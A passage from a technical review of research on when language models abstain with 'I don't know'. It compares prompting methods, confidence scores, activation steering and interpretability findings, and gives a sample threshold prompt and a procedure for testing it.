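|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | no | 97% | 53% | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 29% | 22% | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
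| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | no | 99.9% | 44% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | yes | 70% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 96% | 68% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | yes | 0.2% | 12% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The same sentence led the three models to abstain at very different thresholds. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 mini gave about 45 right and 52 wrong answers without permission to say "I don't know", and 23 right and 6 wrong answers with it. That is an improvement if wrong answers do a lot of harm, but the model also lost about half of its right answers. Gemini still gave most of its right answers and about half of its wrong ones. Llama answered only about 30 questions in the whole set, although about 32% of its best guesses were right.

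The request for a best guess may have encouraged models to abstain, because they could say "I don't know" and still give their answer on the next line. Coverage might differ without that request, so developers should measure it with the exact prompt they plan to use.

Permission helped much less on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 harder questions. GPT-5 mini went from answering every question to answering 16% of them, but the share of its answers that were wrong fell only from 87% to 82%. Llama answered none of the questions. By contrast, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini abstained on 63% of the original SimpleQA questions without any instruction. They ran it with default settings instead of minimal reasoning, which may have affected abstention more than any prompt wording did.

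### I-CALM at equal coverage

Zong and colleagues propose a prompt, I-CALM, that combines a scoring rule, a request for a confidence between 0 and 1, and five principles about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity. The stated rule gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know". Abstaining therefore has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 70%, though the prompt doesn't include that figure.

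The researchers compared I-CALM with two programs that rank answers and keep only the highest-scoring ones. One ranks them by the confidence the model states when given a simpler prompt, and the other by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Each program kept as many answers as I-CALM gave, so no method could look better just by answering fewer questions. Only Llama, which the researchers ran themselves, provided token probabilities.

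| Model | Method | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Capture | Retention | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | verbal confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | verbal confidence | 71% | 33.0% | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32.2% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | token probability | 45% | 60.5% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
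| Llama 3 8B | verbal confidence | 45% | 57.1% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 51.5% | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The paper's main result is that I-CALM improves *J* by an average of 28.7% over the strongest of these baselines. *J* was 8% lower for GPT-5 mini, 16% higher for Gemini and 78% higher for Llama, so the average depends almost entirely on Llama, the weakest model.

Even for Llama, *J* overstates the difference. Out of 100 questions, Llama gave about 22 right and 23 wrong answers with I-CALM, and about 18 right and 27 wrong with the token-probability program. The gap in *J* looks larger partly because Llama's best guesses were worse under I-CALM. Counting both answers and withheld guesses, Llama got 27% of questions right with I-CALM and 32% with the prompt that the token-probability program used. Retention is the share of the model's own right answers that it gave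 instead of withholding, so a prompt can raise retention just by making the withheld guesses worse.

The token-probability program was also at a disadvantage because it took its answers from the plain-permission prompt, under which Llama wrote "I don't know" to almost everything. Nearly all the probabilities therefore belonged to guesses that followed an abstention, and they may have been less informative than those of direct answers. One score's poor result on one small model under an unusual prompt doesn't show that verbal confidence is generally better.

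On SimpleQA-Verified, I-CALM again beat both programs on Llama, but 91% of the answers Llama still gave were wrong. On TriviaQA, the full prompt had little effect on the stronger models, which already made few mistakes. Gemini's error rate among the questions it answered was 7.8% with no special instructions and 8.0% with I-CALM. Weaker models improved much more, with the rate falling from 43% to 28% for Llama and from 59% to 46% for Qwen3 4B, another small model. Most of Llama's improvement didn't come from abstaining, though. Its error rate was already 29% when the prompt included only the request for a confidence and the payoffs for right and wrong answers, and it answered 99.5% of the questions in that case.

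### What each part of the prompt contributes

Zong and colleagues removed the three parts of I-CALM one at a time with GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| Prompt | Coverage | Error rate among answers | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 69% | 42% | 0.38 |

When the prompt didn't ask for a confidence, the model abstained on three quarters of the questions, about as often as with plain permission to abstain. Asking for a confidence made it answer more than twice as many questions and choose more accurately which ones to leave unanswered. The five principles together lowered the error rate among answers from 41.8% to 35.5%. "Do not make assumptions without evidence" alone lowered it to 36.5%, and the other four together lowered it to 37.5%, so no single principle accounts for the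 effect.

If the model treats the payoffs as a rule, its coverage should fall as the reward for abstaining rises. The researchers tried four rewards for abstaining, keeping the payoffs at +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Coverage, no principles | Error rate | Coverage, with principles | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none stated | 50% | 85% | 49% | – | – |
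| 0.2 | 60% | 69% | 42% | 59% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 69% | 42% | 56% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 42% | 59% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 65% | 40% | 61% | 38% |

Mentioning a reward lowered coverage by about 16 percentage points, but the size of the reward hardly mattered. With the principles included, the model answered slightly more questions at a reward of 0.8 than at 0.2. GPT-4o mini behaved similarly. Without the principles, its coverage stayed between 61% and 62% at all four rewards.

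More extreme payoffs confirm this. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have raised the threshold from 70% to over 99%. But without the principles, GPT-5 mini's coverage stayed at 69%, and it still answered about 29% of all questions wrong. Under the announced rule, it would have lost an average of about 29 points per question, while always abstaining would have earned 0.4. A reward of 40 points for abstaining reduced coverage to about 43%, but the model should not have answered any questions, since a right answer earned only 1 point.

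GPT-5 mini didn't score well under I-CALM's standard payoffs either. It earned an average of 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by always abstaining. To beat that, more than 70% of its answers had to be right, and only 64.5% were. With plain permission to abstain, which mentions no points, it would have earned about 0.45 under the same rule, because 78% of the answers it gave were right. Stating payoffs in the prompt made the model more cautious in general, but the developer can't rely on them to set a particular threshold.

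### Stated penalties with larger models

Kalai and colleagues tested prompts that stated a scoring rule on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using four frontier models from early 2026. The prompts gave partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for wrong answers. For example, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer sets the same 75% confidence threshold for answering as a penalty of 3. A small test suggested that the models perform similarly when the prompt states a penalty instead.

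They combined the stated rule with their two-sample check, in which the model abstains unless it judges two of its own answers consistent. The table gives the average score per question, with 1 point deducted for each wrong answer. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Neither | Stated rule | Two-sample check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
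| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, especially GPT-5 and Grok 4. Without the rule, about 44% of GPT-5's responses were wrong. With it, at most about 32% were wrong, assuming GPT-5 answered no more than 50% of the questions correctly, as it did when told to guess. For Grok 4, the same calculation gives a fall from 47% to at most 27%.

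The rule was much less effective when the penalty for mistakes was higher. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have been better. This means more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. They still responded better than GPT-5 mini did in the PopQA test, possibly because they could reason before answering.

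The check did at least as well as the stated rule for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and nearly as well for Grok 4. Readers can estimate its effect from the scores without a stated rule.

| Model | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Capture | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
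| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.92 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had already abstained on about a third of the questions, and the check caught only a third of its remaining errors. For most of the errors the check missed, the model's two answers must have agreed closely enough to pass. Like semantic entropy, the check can't catch a mistake that the model repeats.

The check also improved scores at penalties of 3 and 9. When the rule gave no credit for abstaining, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. The method takes three calls per question instead of one. With only two samples, developers can adjust only how strictly the model judges agreement. Finer control requires more samples or a separate confidence score.

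### A prompt with a threshold, and how to test it

For a penalty of 3, a prompt could read:

> Answer the question below. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" earns 0. Answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be right.
>
> On the first line, write your answer or "I don't know". On the second line, write the probability, from 0 to 1, that your best answer is right.

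The prompt states both the rule and the threshold, gives abstaining a fixed form and produces a confidence for every question. The experiments above suggest that many models won't follow the 75% exactly, so the developer should test it on graded questions from the system's real traffic:

1. Run the questions with an instruction to always guess. This shows what the model would get right without the option, and a separate run avoids putting a request for a guess into the final prompt.
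2. Run the final prompt and calculate coverage, the error rate among answers, capture and retention. If the model gives 200 answers and 20% are wrong, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way.
3. Repeat the run with a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%, then with a penalty of 9 and a threshold of 90%. If coverage barely changes, the model is reacting to the presence of a rule and not to the threshold.
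4. Check the answers near the threshold. Those the model gave with the lowest confidence should be right more than 75% of the time, and the guesses on questions where it abstained should be right less often than that. If 85% of those guesses are right, the model is abstaining too much.
5. Compare the total score with always answering, always abstaining and plain permission.

Each question format needs its own test, because some models overuse the option on true/false questions.

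If the model does not follow the threshold, a program can apply one to the verbal confidence instead. Zong and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini, using a fifth of the PopQA questions to choose the cut-off and the rest to check it. They calculated an upper bound on the error rate for each of 101 cut-offs, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, so that all the bounds would hold at once with 95% probability. The program then used the lowest cut-off whose bound met the target and applied it to the best guesses as well as the answers.

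With a target error rate of 30%, the cut-off for the full I-CALM prompt was 0.74. On the remaining questions, the program let through 43% of answers, and 24% of those were wrong. The version without the principles did about as well, with 44% let through and 25% of those wrong. At a target of 20%, the version without the principles answered 25% of the questions and full I-CALM answered 16%, so the principles were no help once a program made the decision. At a target of 10%, no cut-off qualified with either prompt, and the program withheld every answer.

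## Whether models choose the option when their probabilities are low

The prompting experiments show how often models abstain, but most don't show whether models abstain on the questions where their token probabilities are low. To find out, researchers have to measure the probabilities without an abstention option, then add the option and see which questions the model declines.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, made this comparison with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple choice and had a small language model write the wrong options. The experiment had four phases:

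1. Each model picked one of the four answers and couldn't abstain.
2. Each model saw the same questions again, with "5" as a way to abstain.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence, and counted how often it abstained.
4. The prompt told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold.

The main confidence score is the probability of the answer the model picked when it couldn't abstain. The researchers corrected overconfidence with temperature scaling, using temperatures of 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek tended to write more than the single digit requested, which may have pushed the probability of its final digit towards 1.

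### Errors with and without the option

Adding the option lowered the error rate among the questions answered for all four models. Capture and retention in this table are estimates that assume each model would also have got right, without the option, every question it got right with it.

| Model | Abstained | Error rate without the option | Error rate among answers with it | Capture | Retention | *J* |
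|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 36% | 31% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 45% | 43% | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 32% | 23% | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 34% | 29% | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

(The error rates come from the paper's counts of right and wrong responses. Its stated accuracies for Gemma and Qwen are two to three points higher than those counts imply.)

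The models were only slightly better than random at choosing which questions to decline. GPT-4o would have correctly answered about 60% of the questions it declined, and DeepSeek declined four fifths of the questions it would have got right.

Their token probabilities could have supported better choices about when to answer. On these questions, the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.70 for Qwen, 0.68 for DeepSeek and 0.63 for Gemma. The paper's main text reports 0.90 for GPT-4o, but that figure comes from the separate questions used for calibration. If the scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier conversion from AUROC to error rates, an external fallback that gave as many answers as GPT-4o did would have an error rate of about 18%, instead of 31%. The estimates for the other models are 22% for Qwen, 14% for DeepSeek and 40% for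 Gemma. DeepSeek's is the least certain because it depends on the few answers with the highest scores.

The prompt may explain some of the poor choices. According to the prompt, some questions might have no correct option, and the model should choose 5 if it didn't see a clearly correct one. Every question did have a correct option, but the model could choose 5 to mean either "none of these is right" or "I don't know", the same ambiguity as in Madhusudhan and colleagues' merged option. In the paper's example, which asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the option marked correct is "Michael Sugeno", but the winner was Michio Sugeno. If the models saw that spelling, a model that could name the winner correctly had a good reason to choose 5.

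Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. That was about 40 abstentions, too few to show much about when the model abstains. But leaving it out means the results describe only models that use the option often. With the same prompt, abstention rates ranged from 4% to 82% across models, so a developer can't assume that a new model will use the option at all.

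### The implicit threshold

To measure how closely abstention follows confidence, the researchers fitted a logistic model, an S-shaped curve that converts a weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}}$$

*C* is the confidence score. *D* is the share of 20 runs, with the options in different orders, in which GPT-4o got the question right, so a higher *D* means an easier question. The fitting procedure chooses the three weights. If *β*<sub>C</sub> is negative, the model abstains less as its confidence rises. The chance of abstaining is 50% when the sum in the exponent is zero, which happens at a confidence of

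$$C_{50} = -\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D D}{\beta_C}$$

The researchers call this the implicit threshold, because it does not appear in the prompt. For Qwen, the weights are *β*<sub>0</sub> = 3.017, *β*<sub>C</sub> = −4.510 and *β*<sub>D</sub> = 0.041. The average question has a *D* of 0.65, so the implicit threshold is 3.04/4.51, or 67.5%.

The same calculation gives 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma. The paper reports 77% for GPT-4o, but the weights it lists for the model with confidence alone give 56%. The table below uses those weights.

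| Model | Implicit threshold | Abstains at 0.40 | Abstains at 0.60 | Abstains at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 69% | 46% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 48% | 23% | 9% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 74% | 87% | 69% | 42% |
| Qwen 80B | 67.5% | 78% | 58% | 36% |

All four models abstain more when their confidence is low, but none has a sharp cut-off. Gemma still answers about half the questions at a confidence of 0.40, and DeepSeek declines to answer more than two fifths at 0.80.

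Confidence predicted abstention much better than anything else the researchers measured, including the question's difficulty, wording and topic, and how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. For GPT-4o, the standardised effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other factor. But all the predictors were weak, including confidence. A pseudo-*R*² of 0 means that a statistical model does no better than predicting the average abstention rate every time, and 1 means that it predicts perfectly. The value was 0.106 with confidence alone and 0.019 with difficulty alone.

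Random sampling may explain DeepSeek's gradual curve, but not the other models' curves, because those models always picked their most probable option. If the abstention option had a fixed weight relative to the four answers, it would have produced a sharp threshold, so its weight must have varied from question to question. Adding the option also changed how the answers ranked by probability. Gemma's original choice was still the most probable of the four answers 78% of the time when it answered and 67% of the time when it abstained.

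### Steering Gemma towards high or low confidence

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other. Kumaran and colleagues therefore used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

The researchers chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, its best answer was far more probable than option 5, and on the other 25 the two probabilities were close. They used the average difference between the activations in the two groups as a "high confidence" vector and reversed it to get a "low confidence" vector. They scaled each vector to a few per cent of the size of the activations and added it to them while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

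Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. Steering had the largest effect in the middle layers.

The researchers conclude that confidence drives abstention. But they built the vector from the gap between the best answer and option 5, the option to abstain, so it may represent a general tendency to choose option 5 as much as confidence in an answer. In a follow-up analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule. But their measure of confidence includes the probability of option 5, and Gemma abstained whenever that option was the most probable, so the analysis partly uses the model's tendency to abstain to explain why it abstains.

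Steering also did little to improve which questions Gemma declined. Its answers were 53.7% accurate when it answered 93% of the questions and 59.2% accurate when it answered 33.5%. Moving from the first setting to the second withheld about 68% of the wrong answers but also 60% of the right ones, for a *J* of only 0.08. A developer could use such a vector to change how often an open-weight model abstains, but would need another method to make it abstain on the questions it would get wrong.

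### Instructed thresholds

In the final phase, the researchers prompted the model to estimate its confidence silently, answer if the estimate was above a threshold *T*, and otherwise output 5 to ask an all-knowing model for help. They tried thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

They added *T* to the logistic model and solved for the threshold at which a model with a given confidence abstains half the time. Leaving out difficulty, the result is a straight line:

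$$T_{50} = \text{scale} \times C + \text{shift}$$

A model that followed the instruction would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so at 80% confidence it would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%. The "softness" in the table is how far the threshold has to rise to multiply the odds of abstaining by *e* (about 2.7). A sharp cut-off would have a softness close to zero.

| Model | Scale | Shift | *T*<sub>50</sub> at 80% confidence | Softness |
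|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% | 31 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% | 17 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% | 39 points |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% | 29 points |

GPT-4o was much too cautious. According to its fitted line, even with a threshold of 0%, when it should always answer, it would abstain half the time at a confidence of 54%. The paper describes DeepSeek as nearly ideal, but this leaves out difficulty, which amounts to assuming that every question is one GPT-4o never got right. For a question of average difficulty, the paper's weights give DeepSeek a *T*<sub>50</sub> of about 96% and Gemma one of about 62%.

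Higher thresholds made the models abstain more, but only gradually. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% multiplied DeepSeek's odds of abstaining by less than 3. For GPT-4o, each 10-point increase in the threshold raised accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1.1 percentage points, so users can infer little about the accuracy they will get from the threshold in the prompt.

Gemma's result also depended on the wording of the prompt. With the wording used for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so high abstention wasn't limited to the chosen wording, but the reported result comes from the prompt that Gemma responded to most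 strongly.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a clearer failure in a test that included newer models, such as the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts stated a penalty for wrong answers instead of a confidence threshold. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, since a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. But the models still answered when their stated confidence was too low to justify it. Using a rule to decide when to abstain, based on that same confidence, would have raised their scores significantly. Similarly, Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini hardly reacted to the size of the payoffs.

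### Verbal confidence as a second influence

Kumaran and colleagues also measured verbal confidence. In a separate call, they showed each model the question and its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For each score, the table shows how well it separated right answers from wrong ones and how well it predicted abstention. The pseudo-*R*² figures also include the question's difficulty, wording and searchability.

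| Model | AUROC, log-probability | AUROC, verbal | Pseudo-*R*², neither | Pseudo-*R*², log-probability | Pseudo-*R*², verbal | Pseudo-*R*², both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

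Verbal confidence was only slightly better than chance at identifying right answers, yet it predicted abstention about as well as the log-probabilities did. Each score added information that the other lacked. To the extent that abstention follows verbal confidence, that score's weakness at identifying right answers helps to explain why the models declined so many questions they would have got right.

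In the run without the option, Gemma's activations just before it answered contained information about which questions it would later decline, beyond what either score could predict. The researchers don't know what this further influence is, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge of the right answer. A classifier they trained to predict correctness from the same activations did not improve the prediction of abstention.

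They interpret the two scores as partial measures of a richer internal sense of confidence, similar to the one psychologists study in people. The data also fit a simpler explanation, in which several unrelated properties of the question and prompt make option 5 more or less probable.

All of these models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to reasoning models, which can reconsider an answer many times before giving it.

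### The commit-abstain margin

On an open question, a model can abstain in many different ways, so there is no option 5 whose probability a researcher can read. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, solve this by looking at the first token of the response. They collected the tokens with which models begin responses such as "I don't know" or "The context is insufficient", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

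$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

where the two terms are the highest logit among answering tokens and the highest among abstaining tokens. A positive margin means that the model favours answering. At a temperature of 1, the margin is also the difference between the two log-probabilities. One of the researchers' examples is an unanswerable question on which the margin was 3.25, so the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining token.

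The margin compares two probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether both are low. If the best answering token has a probability of 5% and the best abstaining token has 1%, the model favours answering.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions were general questions with no known answer in the first set, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer in the second, and multi-step questions with a supporting document missing in the third. The sign of the margin at the first token matched whether the model went on to answer or say "I don't know" 97.6% of the time.

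The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91. Still, it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

As well as answering too often, the models favoured abstaining on 32% of the answerable held-out questions. A developer who can read the first token's log-probabilities could compute the margin and move the cut-off away from zero, which would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. When the interface returns only the top 20 tokens, this works only if an abstaining token is among them.

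### Early answers and late corrections

A language model's layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons, which process each token's information separately. Each component adds a vector to a running total, and the final total determines the logits. The margin is therefore approximately the sum of one contribution from each component. Positive contributions raise the probability of answering relative to abstaining, and negative ones lower it.

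Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that matter most by giving each one a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them all. A component counted as answer-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if it stayed closed despite the pressure to open. In the median model, only about 5% of components met either condition. The researchers call this group the commit-abstain circuit.

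The components that promote answering tend to come earlier than those that promote abstention. About two thirds of the way through the network, every model had more than twice as many answer-promoting components as abstention-promoting ones, and the numbers became nearly equal only in the last layers. The running total also moved towards answering for the first 80% of the layers, even on unanswerable questions where the model eventually abstained. It then fell sharply on those questions, but kept rising for a while on the unanswerable questions that the model went on to answer. According to the researchers, the model fails to abstain because the late correction is too small.

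Two interventions tested this account. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components by up to three times reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions on which it abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answer-promoting components had the opposite effect. Much stronger amplification of the answer-promoting components could almost eliminate abstentions on answerable questions, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstention-promoting components were amplified a thousandfold.

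When the researchers removed the answer-promoting components, the models answered more often, with 31.7% of decisions changing from abstaining to answering and 3.4% changing the other way. The AUROC also fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed the same number of random components. The label "answer-promoting" is therefore misleading if it suggests that these components only make the model more likely to answer. The gates identify components that contribute more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so these components also help the model distinguish between the two.

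The margin is a sum of contributions from different components, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide from the individual contributions whether the model should answer.

| Decision rule | AUROC | Right decisions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the margin | 0.78 | 69.2% | 32.0% |
| Trained policy | 0.86 | 81.4% | 12.7% |

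The policy made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often. A better cut-off can't explain all of this improvement, because AUROC also rose. A network trained on the same number of random components was right only 69% of the time. The policy also did better than the margin on two question sets it hadn't seen in training, by an average of 6.9 points. But most of the improvement came from fewer needless abstentions. If half of the test questions were unanswerable, as the baseline figures imply, the model still answered about 25% of those, down from about 30%.

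In the same test, semantic entropy detected unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.53, close to chance. This agrees with Tomani and colleagues' finding that log-probabilities don't reveal such questions. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so it can't show whether the policy would catch an invented birthday.

### Familiar names and the default "can't answer" response

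Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to questions about people it does and doesn't know about. The researchers traced how groups of activations, called features, influence each other inside the model. They found "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever someone asks a question. If the question is about a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers asked about "Michael Batkin", a name the model didn't know, the "can't answer" features stayed active and Claude declined to answer.

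To test this, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, and Claude consistently answered that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention if the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually led the model to decline. Familiarity with a name is a reasonable guide to whether the model knows a fact about the person, but it is less reliable for minor details about famous people. On such questions, the model may give a low-probability answer because the name alone has turned off the "I don't know" response.

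An earlier study of other models supports the central idea. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found directions in the activations that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete. They report that steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent facts about ones it didn't.

Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that understanding a single prompt takes a few hours. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan. The study explains a handful of cases and doesn't estimate how many hallucinations begin this way.

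Its account also seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models lean towards answering until the last layers. The studies used different models, methods and kinds of question, so both could be right. In both, the decision depends on more than how probable the best answer is.

### Doubt in the wording and doubt in the samples

A model can also express doubt without abstaining. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) define verbal uncertainty as the doubt a listener would hear in an answer, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has more of it than "Bournemouth". Unlike verbal confidence, this doesn't require asking the model how sure it is. They had another language model score answers for verbal uncertainty, and compared the scores with semantic entropy, which they call semantic uncertainty.

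If models expressed their doubts faithfully, the two would rise and fall together. The table shows the correlation between them, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Semantic entropy correlates only weakly with the doubt expressed in the wording for the smaller models, particularly on PopQA's obscure subjects. This is partly due to how semantic entropy is measured. If a model responds "I don't know" in every sample, all the samples have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is low even though the wording expresses high doubt. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 43% of the PopQA questions, which probably lowered its correlation. Confidently worded answers with high semantic entropy are more worrying, and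 Ji and colleagues found that many of these were hallucinations.

Detecting hallucinations with both kinds of uncertainty gave an average AUROC of 0.72 across the three smaller models and three question sets, compared with 0.67 for either alone. The researchers counted abstentions as non-hallucinations, so some of the gain may come from recognising that a response contains no answer.

They also found a single direction in the activations that controls how much doubt a model expresses on all three question sets. For a suspected hallucination, their method shifts the activations along this direction by an amount that depends on the gap between semantic and verbal uncertainty. The table shows averages over the question sets.

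| Model | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Wrong and confident, after | Right, before | Right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 35.4% | 29.1% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 43.1% | 34.6% | 35.7% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% | 27.0% | 23.5% | 64.1% | 62.9% |

The paper's main result is that confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average. Wrong answers of any kind fell by only about 16%, because some confident wrong answers became hedged wrong answers. The models lost few right answers. Mistral, for example, lost about one for every six wrong answers it stopped giving. However, adding random vectors of the same strength also helped. For Llama 3.1 8B, random vectors produced about three quarters of the improvement on TriviaQA and about two fifths on NQ-Open and PopQA.

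### What happens to a low-probability answer

A low answer probability makes models more likely to abstain in the multiple-choice tests, but it isn't enough by itself. A model abstains only if an abstaining response is more probable than any answer, which depends on the prompt, how familiar the names in the question are, and other influences that researchers haven't identified.

On open questions, a model that writes in full sentences may also commit to answering before its token probabilities drop. Its first token nearly always settles whether it answers, but the low probability often appears later. If a response begins "She was born on", the first word may have had a high probability even though no date does. By the time the model reaches the date, "I don't know" no longer fits the sentence. Asking for either the date alone or "I don't know" makes the model choose between them at the first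 token.

An external fallback can catch these answers because it checks the token probabilities after the model has written its answer. It works best alongside an abstention option if the two catch different errors. To test this, a developer can run labelled questions without the option and record a confidence score for each, then run them again with the option and sort the results into four groups.

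| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability without the option | a fallback could block these | the option works as intended |
| High probability without the option | the option works as intended | possible right answers lost |

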